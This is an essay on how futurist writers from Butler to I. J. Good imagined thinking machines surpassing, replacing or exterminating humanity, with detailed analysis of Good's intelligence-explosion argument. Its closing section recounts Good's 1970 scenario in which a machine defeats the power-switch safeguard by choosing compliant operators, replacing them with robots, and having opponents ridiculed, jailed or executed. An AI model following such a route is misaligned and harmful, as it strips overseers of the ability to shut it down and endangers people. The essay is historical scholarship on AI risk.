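# Artificial intelligence and human extinction in 1960s futurist writing

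## What exactly is being looked for, and what had been said before 1960?

Futurist writing is non-fiction about the long-term future. In the 1960s, scientists, essayists and professional forecasters wrote a good deal of it, and some discussed the electronic computer, then in its second decade, and the thinking machines that might develop from it. The question here is whether any of them believed such machines could cause human extinction, and whether they connected that outcome with machines that improve themselves. Novels, plays and films took up the same ideas, but fiction counts as separate evidence because depicting extinction is not the same as forecasting it.

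*AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about artificial intelligence (AI) as a possible catastrophe, begins with an 1863 newspaper letter by the English writer Samuel Butler, under the label "existential risk". That term dates from the early 2000s and covers both extinction and the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. In the letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, printed in The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, Butler predicts that machines will rule the world. He also writes, in a passage the timeline's quotation skips, that people will live on under them, probably in greater comfort than before. The label therefore roughly fits his prediction if permanent subjection counts as ruin, but not if readers take it to mean extinction.

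### Four claims and two tests

The weakest claim in this area is *surpassing*, the claim that machines will become more intelligent than people. An author who expects a computer to reason better than every living scientist has made this claim, but has not said who will rule or who will survive.

*Loss of control* means that machines will act against human wishes or govern people, who may go on living. Jack Williamson's novelette *With Folded Hands* (1947) is a clear example. Its machines are ordered to serve people and guard them from harm, and they do so by interfering in every part of life and lobotomising anyone who resists. The human race survives, but under the machines' control.

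*Replacement* means that machines will succeed humanity as the leading form of intelligence, whether or not people survive. Cars, for example, replaced horses as everyday transport, but horses still exist. *Extinction* means that no human beings will be left, though the machines will keep running.

Machines could surpass humans, escape their control or replace them without causing human extinction, which could also happen without any of these. If a faulty warning system set off a nuclear war, for example, the war might kill everyone even though no machine had surpassed human intelligence. A text may therefore make one of these claims without making the others, so a reader has to check for each.

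Two further tests concern the argument around the claim. The first is about the cause, which must be a machine that improves itself, either by making itself more capable or by designing a more capable successor. It is easy to read this idea into old texts, because the Victorians were already fascinated by machines that make machines. The narrator of Benjamin Disraeli's novel *Coningsby* (1844) calls the sight of them in industrial Manchester the "mystery of mysteries", a passage quoted in *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about self-reproducing machines. But a lathe that cuts the parts of another lathe only helps to reproduce it, and if the new lathe is better, that is because an engineer made it better.

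The other test is whether the writer presents the outcome as a real prospect. A satire or thought experiment can contain every step of an argument even if its author doesn't expect the outcome to happen. This is the hardest question to settle about the two most important writers before 1960.

### Samuel Butler's machines

Butler was a young Cambridge graduate with a sheep run in New Zealand's South Island when he read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. His letter of 13 June 1863, signed "Cellarius", applies the theory to machinery. Butler argues that between the lever and the engines of the steamship *Great Eastern*, machinery had developed so fast that animals and plants seemed almost stationary by comparison. He proposes to treat machines as a new kingdom of life, in which watches descend from clocks and usefulness to people takes the place of natural selection. He then asks which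 creature will succeed man as master of the earth, and answers that people are building it. Every day they give machines more of a "self-regulating, self-acting power", which will do for machines what intellect has done for humanity. He predicts that in the course of ages people will find themselves the inferior race.

Butler predicts that man will be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. Man "will continue to exist, nay even to improve", because people and machines need each other. Machines depend on people to feed them, repair them and, above all, help them reproduce, so if mankind died out, the machines would be as badly off or worse. Butler recognises that this dependence lasts only until machines develop reproductive organs of their own, and he grants that they may, since people would like nothing better. He jokes about the courtship of steam engines but does not ask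 what use self-reproducing machines would have for people.

As a remedy, he still calls for war to the death and the destruction of every machine, without exception, and adds that if this is impossible, the servitude has already begun. The evil he warns of is bondage. He describes machines surpassing humans, escaping their control and replacing them, but he expressly denies that humans will go extinct, at least while machines need people to help them reproduce. The letter also fails the test of cause, because people make all the improvements to the machines.

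Butler reworked the idea into three chapters of his novel *Erewhon* (1872), which present the contents of a book explaining why a country destroyed most of its machines long ago. He now answers the problem of reproduction by arguing that a machine need not copy itself unaided to count as reproducing, since plants rely on bees and most machines are already made by other machines. The chapters are also darker. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), a survey of early writing on evolving machines, describes Butler's machines as evolving into parasites that live off the human taste for material comfort. They may also even out the differences between strong and weak people, so that selection stops working on the human body and it dwindles into a rudimentary organ.

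Butler's chapters come close to the idea of runaway improvement. He sees no limit to what machines may become if improvements accumulate from one generation to the next. But he has people spending enormous labour on making machines "breed better and better", and he imagines the human race degenerating rather than dying out.

Butler soon denied believing that machines would supplant the human race. In a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872, weeks after *Erewhon* appeared, he called the theory "obviously absurd". He wrote that he had first worked it up "for mere fun" and had put it into the novel to show how plausible an absurd proposition can look with a little ingenuity. His target was a theological work, Joseph Butler's *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), and its way of arguing by analogy. In the preface to the second edition of *Erewhon*, dated 9 June 1872, he repeated in public that he had never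 meant to laugh at Darwin. In another letter, he promised Darwin a copy of that edition, which would correct the record about his "having intended no villainy by the machines".

There is some reason to discount this, because Butler was writing to a man he admired and feared he had insulted, and people in that position play things down. He had also returned to the subject repeatedly over nine years, which suggests it was more than a joke to him. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, commentators still disagree on whether he meant to support or criticise Darwin's theory. In *Irony with a Point*, a study of Alan Turing's humour, Gonçalves (2023) quotes a later book of Butler's, *Unconscious Memory* (1880). In it Butler recalls asking himself, apparently in earnest, whether living things might be only very intricate mechanisms and, if so, why machines should not become complicated enough to count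 as alive.

But it is a question about what life is, and a person can take it seriously without expecting machines to rule people. Butler's later account supports this reading. In the 1901 preface to *Erewhon*, he recalled writing another article for The Press that looked at machines from a different point of view. He said that view led him to the theory in his book *Life and Habit*, and he still thought the outline of that theory quite sound. The article was almost certainly *Lucubratio Ebria* (1865), which describes tools and machines as extra limbs that people have added to their bodies. So the view he kept was the one in which machines are part of us. As a forecast of machine rule, Butler's writing probably fails the test of real prospect, though later readers could still take it as one. They could easily find the letter, which was reprinted in *The Note-Books of Samuel Butler* (1912),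 according to a prefatory note in *A First Year in Canterbury Settlement*, a collection of his early pieces.

### Extinction in Eliot and Čapek

George Eliot described the human extinction that Butler had left out. Her last book, *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), is a collection of essays by an imaginary scholar. In one of them, "Shadows of the Coming Race", he discusses machines with an optimistic friend. He foresees machines that supply, repair and reproduce themselves. They put low-skilled workers out of a job and then the most highly skilled. People grow feeble, "pale, pulpy, and cretinous", and finally die out. The machines left on the planet carry on exchanges as intricate as human language, but nothing there is conscious.

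So Eliot, a famous novelist, had published the extinction claim eighty years before the 1960s. Butler believed that she had "cribbed" it from *Erewhon*. *Babbage Meets Darwin* allows that she may have arrived at it independently, since she had read the *Origin* within days of its publication and later became a friend of the Darwins. Eliot removes Butler's safeguard by letting machines reproduce without help, after which nothing in his argument keeps people alive. Her machines maintain and multiply themselves while people decline, but it is not clear that they design better machines. It is hard to say how far Eliot shared the scholar's gloom, because she gave the argument to a character and let a friend contradict him.

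In *R.U.R.* (1920–21), a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek, a factory makes artificial workers and sells them around the world. The workers rebel and deliberately kill every human except one man. One survivor cannot continue the species, so this is effectively human extinction, and a clear case of humans losing control of what they made. The play, whose title is short for "Rossum's Universal Robots", gave English the word "robot", from a Czech word for forced labour.

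Čapek's play *R.U.R.* has little to do with machines that make themselves more intelligent. Its robots are made of artificial flesh, and a human scientist makes the design change that leads to their revolt. They cannot even make more of themselves, because the formula has been burned. The danger comes from people who manufacture a labour force and then lose control of it. Because the play is fiction, it also does not claim that any of this will happen. But the word "robot" spread beyond the play. Gonçalves recounts that when the Manchester philosopher Wolfe Mays attacked Turing's ideas about thinking machines in 1952, he proposed calling such devices "robots" instead of "machines".

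### Turing on the radio, 1951

Alan Turing had described a universal computing machine on paper in 1936, and by 1951 he was working with one of the first real computers, at Manchester University. His mother remembered his fondness for Butler's *Erewhon*, and he listed its machine chapters in the bibliography of his 1950 paper on whether machines can think. In 1951 he gave two radio talks on what might follow if machines could think.

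Turing's talk "Can Digital Computers Think?" aired on 15 May on the BBC's Third Programme, a highbrow evening service, as one of five talks by British computing pioneers. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, cites an estimate of about 90,000 listeners for a typical Third Programme broadcast, with academics and artists heavily represented. Turing argued that a digital computer can stand in for any other calculating machine, so if the brain is a sort of machine, a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain. He added that a machine that thinks might think better than people do.

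Turing said that even if people could keep thinking machines subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel greatly humbled as a species. He compared the danger to that of being superseded by the pig or the rat, but thought the danger from machines was much closer. If it came at all, he said, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. He called it "remote but not astronomically remote" and considered it a fair cause for anxiety.

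Turing mentions the power switch as a concession, observing that even if people kept the upper hand, their pride would suffer. He does not claim that the switch would work or describe what would happen if it failed. In the talk, he therefore presents machines surpassing people as a real possibility and replacement as the danger that goes with it, but leaves open whether people could stay in control. The harm he names is humiliation, and he does not mention deaths.

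Turing went further in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for *The '51 Society*, a BBC Home Service discussion programme produced in Manchester. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that thinking machines were possible and asked what would follow. He expected intellectuals to object for fear of losing their jobs, but thought they would probably be mistaken, since they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were telling them. Once machine thinking had begun, he said, it would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that at some stage we would have to expect them "to take control", in the way Butler describes in *Erewhon*.

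Turing explicitly predicts loss of control and gives reasons for it. He also describes part of a mechanism, since immortal machines that train one another would improve without human help. But they learn as a group of clever students does, which is still some way short of designing their successors. His model for human survival was *Erewhon*, where people end up as the machines' dependants and attendants, and he had just assured the intellectuals that they would be kept busy. He didn't describe anything worse, though a listener could imagine it.

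Scholars disagree about how seriously to take Turing. Jack Copeland, who edited his papers, dismissed the passages on machine takeover in 2004 as "comic-strip stuff". Diane Proudfoot read them as gentle but partly serious mockery of people who panic about machines. Gonçalves rejects both readings and argues that Turing was satirizing intellectuals who guarded their status, and that he hoped machines would humble them and spread power more widely. Gonçalves can point to the same line of thought in Turing's statements every year from 1947 to 1951, including a 1948 report in which Turing described the unwillingness to admit intellectual rivals as "purely emotional". That persistence makes Copeland's reading hard to sustain. Turing evidently believed that machines could outdo people and therefore expected them to take charge, even if the prospect amused him more than it frightened him. He cited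 Butler for this idea, although Butler had told Darwin that it was absurd.

Turing's listeners had little encouragement to worry. Douglas Hartree, who opened the Third Programme series, had told them that a computer carries out its instructions "literally and blindly". The only review of Turing's talk that Jones could find, by Martin Armstrong in the BBC's weekly *The Listener*, objected that the idea of a thinking machine was a misuse of words. Armstrong added that the idea did not frighten him.

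Neither Butler nor Turing had clearly predicted that people would disappear. Eliot and Čapek had imagined it, but they had not blamed machines that redesign themselves. That idea came from mathematicians. John von Neumann argued in lectures of 1948 and 1949 that automata above a certain level of complexity could build others more complex than themselves, and in 1959 the British statistician I. J. Good mentioned machines that design better machines and the possible "extermination of the human race" in the same passage.

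## How did writers of the time think a machine could improve itself?

In the 1940s there was a respectable argument that no machine could build a better one. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it cuts. An automaton that builds another also seems to need a complete description of it, plus rules for building it, so it must be the more complicated of the two. Each generation should then be simpler than the last. John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician who had helped to design some of the first electronic computers, called this decline "degenerative". But he also pointed out that living things reproduce and, through evolution, have had descendants far more complicated than themselves.

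### Von Neumann's threshold

Von Neumann tried to settle the matter with a machine he could describe completely on paper. He outlined it in a September 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, published in 1951. He gave more detail in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, but these came out only in 1966, nine years after his death, in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*.

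Von Neumann's machine floats in a reservoir full of loose parts of about a dozen kinds, such as girders, switches and muscle-like pieces that contract. It consists of a constructor, a copier and a control unit. The constructor reads a coded description of any machine and builds that machine from the parts floating past. The copier duplicates the description. The control unit operates the other two, attaches a copy of the description to the new machine and releases it. If the description is of the constructor, copier and control unit together, the new machine is like the first, has its own copy of the description and can repeat the process. Von Neumann stressed that this isn't circular. The constructor and copier work for any description, so he could define them before choosing the description that refers to them.

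The description can also include another device, which the machine then builds as a by-product each time it reproduces. This allows a simple kind of heredity. A random error in the description of the constructor, copier or control unit leaves the offspring unable to reproduce, but an error in the description of the by-product doesn't affect reproduction and is inherited by every later generation.

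Von Neumann concluded that automata below a certain level of complication can build only automata simpler than themselves, while those above it can build others as complex as themselves or more so. By "complication" he meant how difficult and involved a thing's operations are, rather than how intricate its structure is. He had no good estimate of where the threshold lay, but thought it would be in the millions of parts. In 1949 he described it in the vocabulary of the atomic bomb, which he had worked on during the war. He called it a "critical size", beyond which construction could become "explosive", with each automaton producing others "of higher potentialities than itself".

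The timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity* describes this passage as coming very close to the idea of an intelligence explosion. The wording does, but von Neumann had shown less than it suggests. His construction removed an objection to self-improving machines by showing that a machine can reproduce and pass on changes, but it doesn't explain where a better design would come from. In the 1948 lecture he said that the constructor can build something larger and more complex than itself only if it receives instructions that are presumably larger still. Somebody has to write those instructions, or they have to arise from random errors, most of which are fatal. In a later manuscript von Neumann asked whether automata could evolve into more efficient types, but he didn't answer fully because "efficiency" first needed a clearer meaning.

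In 1952 Warren McCulloch, an American neurophysiologist who had spoken in the discussion after the 1948 lecture, retold von Neumann's proposal and remarked that such a machine could also learn. He said it could therefore make other machines that were better adapted to the environment, or that changed as the environment changed. In McCulloch's version, improvement comes from experience instead of accident. He did not explain in this remark how the lessons one machine had learned would get into the plans for the next.

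A more famous remark connected with von Neumann has little to do with machines improving themselves. In *John von Neumann*, a long obituary, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in the way people live. These seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function behaves too wildly to settle towards any value.

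Ulam's sentence about a "singularity" in the obituary doesn't mention thinking machines, let alone machines that improve themselves. The word only later became a name for the moment when machines overtake people. The sentence follows a remark about whether future civilisations will still value abstract science. Ulam doesn't say which of the two men used the word "singularity". The subject was technical progress in general, and the prediction was that a way of life would end.

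### A program that learned checkers

By the end of the 1950s, a working program could improve through its own activity. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written it to play checkers (draughts), and *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) described how it learned. The program looked ahead at the positions it could reach and gave each one a score. To get the score, it measured features of the position, such as which side had more pieces, multiplied each measurement by a weight and added up the results. The weight determined how strongly a feature counted for or against the position.

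Samuel gave the program the rules, a sense of direction and a list of features that he thought might matter. He didn't specify which features were good or bad, or how much each should count. The program worked that out by playing against a stable copy of itself and adjusting the weights. It also stored positions that came up often, which saved time and let it search further ahead in later games. After 8 or 10 hours of play it could beat Samuel, which showed that a program can be better at a task than the person who wrote it.

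The program could change its weights and its store of positions, but very little else. Samuel described his list of features as redundant and incomplete. The program could learn to ignore a useless feature, but it could not invent a useful one that he had left out. It also could not rewrite the method by which it adjusted the weights, choose a different game or redesign the computer it ran on. When Samuel wanted something better than a weighted sum, he devised it himself. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), his second paper on the program, describes the replacement, a new technique of "signature tables". He reported much stronger play, though the program still could not outplay checkers masters.

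I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the war, had already found a way to describe this limit. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), a lecture given at IBM in December 1958, he defined learning for anything that has an aim and a procedure for achieving it. It learns if it uses experience to modify the procedure in a way that tends to improve it. The method of modification is itself a procedure, which Good called "type II". Experience may improve that too, and so on at each higher level. In these terms, Samuel's program improved its procedure for playing, but Samuel still had to improve the method by which it learned.

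Good also noted that a machine could improve without outside help by rewarding itself whenever it found a better way to classify its experiences, but only if it could recognise that the new way was better. Statisticians could already measure this in simple cases, where the things to be classified fall into clusters of points. For more general cases, Good thought that the machine should favour simple hypotheses, and that even a crude measure of simplicity would be useful.

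### Good's argument

Good treated machine design as one more task a machine could do. Near the end of the 1958 lecture, he supposed that somebody had built a good enough machine, "say at a cost of $100,000,000". People could put it to work designing an even better one, he said, and at that point an "explosion" would clearly occur.

In his 1962 essay *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good explained how people might build a machine that could design a better one. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years were spent in human form, so Good reasoned that most of the difficulty lay in building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought an engineer who could do that could probably build one with a baby's latent intelligence, at many times the expense, and the equivalent of the baby Isaac Newton,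 or better, for a small percentage more. People would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design "a far more economical and larger machine".

Teaching the machine how it is built gives it an advantage that Newton never had. In the 1948 discussion, McCulloch said he envied von Neumann because brain scientists have no blueprint of the machine they study. An artificial brain would come with one, at least in outline. The lizard example is a weaker part of the case, because evolutionary time is a poor guide to how hard something is for an engineer. Good had called natural evolution "extremely wasteful and blind" in 1958.

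The best-known version came three years later, in a paper that grew out of talks Good gave from October 1962 onwards, as a note reprinted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* records. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, compressed the argument into a few lines. With the assumptions it needs written out, it runs like this:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person.
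2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The ultraintelligent machine is therefore a better designer than the people who built it, and it can design a machine better than itself.
4. Each new machine can do the same, and the improvements don't become negligible.
5. The improvements follow one another quickly.
6. Conclusion: there will be an "intelligence explosion", which will leave human intelligence far behind.

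A machine that is better than people at design should be able to design one better than itself, since people, the weaker designers, managed to build it, unless it is already close to the best that anyone could build. The argument is less secure about later improvements, because the definition of an ultraintelligent machine doesn't determine how large they would be or how quickly they would come.

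In 1962 Good allowed that machines might stop improving at some ceiling and turn out to be "merely fantastically useful", good at retrieving information and able to write uninspired music and poetry. He suggested in a note that one possible cause was size, since a brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise, just as a business or a country can be too large. If there was a ceiling, explosive progress would have to come from specially bred human geniuses. Good thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling, though he gave no calculation to support this. He added that if there was one, it might last only until the geniuses tackled it.

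Good also wrote that a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, but that people could get round this by permitting it to improve itself, for example by becoming larger. He made the same point in 1965, when he supposed that the machine might improve gradually. The explosion can therefore take place within a single machine that keeps growing, without that machine having to design a successor.

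Good expected a sudden change mainly because he thought, in 1958, that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a "critical size". The transition from having no very good machine to having a great many excellent ones would then be very short. Von Neumann had used "critical size" for the size at which a machine can build one better than itself, but Good meant the size at which a machine becomes worth having. Good's premise has not held up well, since far weaker programs have been useful for decades. Even in 1958, he saw an exception in attempts to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers, which he valued because they would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

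In 1958 I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or roughly 13 to 30 years, if it came within a century at all. In 1962 he named 1978, twenty years after his 1958 lecture. By 1965 he said only that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not before the end of the century. He based his 1962 estimate of the cost on the human cortex, with its 10,000 million neurons and perhaps a hundred branches on each. He suspected that the estimate was too high, because electronic components would soon work about a million times as fast as a neuron. None of his dates proved right, but that doesn't refute his account of how a machine could improve itself.

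The British scientist B. V. Bowden, who had edited an early popular book on computers, said on television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine with only ordinary human abilities would be a waste of money. But he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost, and he argued that no number of ordinary people could substitute for such a machine.

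Good's reply works only if making a machine more intelligent is cheap once it has reached the human level. He had also assumed this in 1962, when he estimated that a Newton would cost a few per cent more than an ordinary baby. Nobody had built a machine with the intelligence of a lizard, so he had no actual prices on which to base the estimate. If each increase in intelligence cost much more than the last, Bowden's objection would apply again at every step.

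### What the speed depends on

A toy calculation, which is not Good's and uses made-up numbers, shows how much depends on the pace of design. Suppose that the first ultraintelligent machine takes T years to design its successor, and that every later machine does the job r times faster than the one before. The total time in years is

T + T/r + T/r² + T/r³ + …

If r is greater than 1, this sum never exceeds Tr/(r − 1), however many machines there are. With T = 2 and r = 2, the first design takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months and the next three months, and the total approaches four years. If each machine is only 10 per cent faster than the last (r = 1.1), the limit is 22 years.

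No real process could produce an endless series of machines in four years, because someone or something has to build and test each one. If building and testing add six months to each generation, the first ten generations take about nine years instead of four. After that, new machines arrive about twice a year, and the series never ends. Faster thinking does not by itself speed up a factory, though clever machines might design faster factories.

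When design time does not fall, and each machine takes two years to design the next, ten generations take twenty years. If each machine is twice as capable as the one before, the last is still about a thousand times as capable as the first, but the steady pace gives people time to notice and respond.

Design time could easily stay level even as the designers improved, for example if each machine were twice as good at design but faced a problem twice as hard. If the problem became three times as hard at each step, design time would grow from two years to three, then to four and a half. Good's premises give a reason to expect better designers, but they don't specify how quickly the work gets harder. An editor's note at the end of the 1962 essay raised a similar worry about science in general, suggesting that some problems, such as psychical research, might hold up even a very good artificial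 intelligence for a very long time.

The gains could also shrink. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability, and the improvements are worth 50 points, then 25, then 12.5, each half as large as the last. The machines' scores would approach 200 but never pass it, even if every design were finished within four years. But 200 might still be far above any human's score, so refuting the explosion does not refute the claim that machines will surpass people.

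In this argument, people only design the first machine and provide the standard that later machines surpass. The argument doesn't address what happens to people. Von Neumann's automata float among a practically unlimited supply of parts, so they never compete with anyone for materials, and Samuel's program had no aim beyond a game of checkers. In the toy calculation, T and r could have the same values whether the machines cured diseases, governed people or killed them. To argue that an explosion would lead to extinction, a writer also has to say what the machines are trying to do and what power they have to do it. Good addressed the machines' aims in 1958, straight after predicting the explosion, when he wrote that the important thing would be to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

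## Did I. J. Good think self-improving machines would end humanity?

Irving John Good, known as Jack, was the son of a Jewish jeweller who had left Poland to escape pogroms. He had studied mathematics at Cambridge before the reigning British chess champion recruited him to Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat describes him as Turing's chief statistician for much of the war. At Bletchley the two men talked about intelligent machines and automatic chess players, and both later joined the staff at Manchester.

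Good expressed different views about the fate of humanity over forty years. He was a Bayesian, a statistician who treats a belief as a probability and revises it as evidence comes in. Someone who thinks this way can take two opposite outcomes seriously at once, and can move a long way from one towards the other without ever having ruled out either, so his statements are harder to interpret than they look.

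One of Good's early remarks is only about machines surpassing human intellect. In *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines*, Good (1951) guessed that a machine would probably go from being man's intellectual inferior to his superior once it could do its own programming. He cited this review in 1962 and again in 1965 when he described the intelligence explosion.

### From an IBM lecture to a United Nations oracle

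Good first wrote about the end of the human race in the lecture he gave at IBM on 17 December 1958, which the company printed as a research report on 2 June 1959. He was then working for the Royal Naval Scientific Service. Most of the lecture is about perceptrons, simple artificial neural networks that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt was trying to train to recognise shapes. Good discussed humanity's future in a few lines at the end. He said that after the explosion, people would hand all problems of science and technology to machines and would no longer need to work. This would lead either to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem.

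"Extermination" implies that somebody does the killing, but Good gave no motive or method. He didn't say what "the problem" was either. He had just said that nobody would need to work, so he may have meant the problem of what to do with people who have no function. His remedy was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings, which suggests that he thought the danger lay in machines with some other aim. He didn't explain why such a machine would kill everyone rather than just ignore them.

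In both outcomes, the machines decide what happens to people. People influence this only beforehand, by choosing the machines' aims. So Good accepted a large transfer of power to machines as part of Utopia, and he hoped that the right aims would make it safe.

Good probably believed in the danger, since it influenced his research priorities. He valued the simulation work on ordinary computers because it would slow the transition. The passage could still be a joke, since the lecture has several. A page or two earlier, Good says he is "rather shaken" by the idea of a large steel lobster wandering about Westchester County, the area north of New York City where IBM had its laboratory.

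Good does not mention extinction in his 1962 essay. He expected major medical advances every month and a lesser role for human scientists. The problems he foresaw were overpopulation, because the machines would eliminate disease, and unemployment, because they would design efficient low-grade robots. He thought the machines could help with both by making political and economic suggestions. If the suggestions were sensible and came in "impressive status-acquiring boxes", people would at last have an effective *deus ex machina*, the god lowered onto the stage in a Greek play to resolve the plot.

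In 1962, Good worried mainly that the machines might come into conflict with one another. He wanted there to eventually be a single "oracle" under United Nations control. If the first two machines were American and Russian, he thought they could meet at a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and would presumably decide to merge into one. He called this a possible route to world government.

This plan fits oddly with United Nations control. The two machines would settle the Cold War themselves, and Good does not ask whether Washington or Moscow would agree. This could easily count as loss of control under the definitions used here, although he presents it as good news.

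Good briefly repeats the condition he had set in 1958, saying that the machines will be useful if "properly 'motivated'". In a short paragraph on whether a machine can have motives at all, he answers that homing missiles behave as if they did, and that machines might turn out to feel pleasure and pain. Neither answer shows how to give a machine the right motives. Good seems to have taken that for granted in 1962, which explains why the essay is so cheerful. It describes the Utopian side of the choice he had set out at IBM.

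### What did the opening sentence of 1965 mean?

Good developed his best-known paper from talks he gave in Los Angeles in October 1962 and at a meeting of electrical engineers in January 1963. He finished a first draft that April, amended it slightly in May 1964, and published it in 1965. It begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine."

Good does not say at that point what threatens man, and his next sentence is about the need to understand the human brain. He returns to survival when he considers what the machine would be worth. An economist had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world. Good suggests that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes", because it would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely.

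Good also says that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the machine's value could be negative. He describes "the opposite possibility" that the human race will become redundant. In British English, workers are made redundant when their jobs are no longer needed, so he could mean that machines would replace humans without killing them. But he presents redundancy as the opposite of surviving indefinitely, which suggests extinction. He may have meant either, or may not have decided.

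The other sign of danger is the proviso in his most famous sentence. He writes that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". As Barrat points out, this means that Good did not expect people to know how to control the machine themselves. The proviso is somewhat circular, because a machine that gives honest instructions for its own control is already doing what people want, so people can get the instructions only when they need them least. The instructions could still help keep later, cleverer machines docile, if the first machine could foresee how those would behave.

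Later writers often quote the sentence without its proviso, and Good himself was the first to do so. In the conclusions of the same paper, he repeats that the machine will be the last invention man need make and says that it will transform society "in an unimaginable way", but he leaves out the condition that it be docile. He still took the prospect seriously, writing a few pages after the opening that his remarks about the machines' social effects might seem fanciful but were to him "very real and urgent".

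The usual explanation for Good's claim that survival depends on such a machine is the Cold War. Barrat argues that Good saw humanity beset by problems such as the nuclear arms race, war and pollution, which only better thinking could solve. In Barrat's account, machines had helped to save the world at Bletchley Park, and a cleverer one might do it again. Some details fit this explanation. Good gave the first of his talks in October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis. He thanks a typist at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which did research for the American military. He also writes that the machines might solve the problems created by "microbes and men", which is the closest he comes to naming the threats.

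Other details fit less well. Barrat lists President Kennedy's assassination among the events that may have been on Good's mind, but it happened in November 1963, seven months after the first draft. Barrat also reports that Good told his former pupil David Banks in a 1996 interview that the paper came from his study of artificial neural networks. That is a technical reason for writing the paper, but it doesn't explain why he put the survival of man in the first sentence. Good himself later connected that sentence with the Cold War.

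The Cold War could make the sentence almost literally true. Suppose, to invent a number, that each year there is a 1 per cent chance of a war that kills everyone. The chance of surviving 20 years is then about 82 per cent, 40 years about 67 per cent, and 300 years about 5 per cent. If the yearly risk never falls, even a tiny risk makes the chance of surviving indefinitely zero. That chance can be good only if something keeps reducing the danger. If only an ultraintelligent machine could do that, survival would depend on building one. Building it early would also matter, because finishing it in 40 years instead of 20 would lower humanity's chance of surviving until then by 15 percentage points.

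If Good meant the sentence literally, its weak point is that he neither made this calculation nor argued that people could not reduce the risk themselves, for instance through treaties.

He may also have been exaggerating on purpose. He thought it would cost about a hundred billion dollars to simulate all the neurons in a person, and doubted that anyone would provide more than a small fraction of that before seeing a working machine. He also wrote that no such machine would reach the drawing board until "many people have talked big, and others have built small". His opening sentence, which makes the survival of the species depend on his own subject, certainly counts as talking big. But he later treated the sentence as an opinion he had held, so it was probably more than a sales pitch.

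Whatever its purpose, Good's first sentence does not contradict what he had said at IBM. If survival depends on a machine, people will not survive without it, but they might not survive with it either, just as a patient who needs an operation to live may die during it. Good's proviso about docility concerns the danger of having the machine.

### Playing with fire

In the 1960s, Good wrote that if we build an ultraintelligent machine, "we will be playing with fire". He added that we had played with fire before, and that it had helped to keep the other animals at bay. The remark is known from *The Mind of the Machine*, an essay by the British writer Arthur C. Clarke in the December 1968 issue of Playboy. Clarke says only that Good "has written" it. He may have had it from Good directly, since he had recently worked on the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, for which Good was an adviser. The remark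 does not appear in Good's 1962 essay or in the parts of his 1965 paper that discuss the machine's value and dangers. It probably dates from between 1963 and 1968, since Good was using the word "ultraintelligent" by the time he drafted the 1965 paper.

Good's comparison with fire is reassuring, because although fire kills people, those who learned to manage it did much better than those who didn't. Clarke saw the flaw and replied that when the machine arrives, we may be the "other animals", and "look what's happened to them". Good knew better than most people that a machine that designs better machines differs from fire, which has no plans and can't study and improve itself. Clarke also reported Good's belief that the survival of civilisation may depend on such machines, because they could solve all our problems. As late as 1968, a reader who followed Good's work could find both the hope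 and the danger in it.

### Why the power switch might fail

Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades and stressed both its promise and its dangers. In the paper, published in the first issue of the *International Journal of Environmental Studies*, he proposed that somebody start an association to deal with the dangers. In a passage quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, he explained that even if the chance of having the machine soon was small, the consequences would be so large, "good or bad", that it was not too early to consider them. He said he raised the matter mainly because he hoped people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980.

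Turing had mentioned in 1951 that people might keep thinking machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. Good described how a machine could get around this safeguard. It could recommend its own operators, choosing older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and suggest that they be well paid. Then it could replace them with robots, so that no human was near the switch. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks", a play on the Luddites, the English workers who smashed textile machinery in the 1810s. If ridicule failed, it could have them imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people must watch the "motivation" of machines as carefully as that of politicians.

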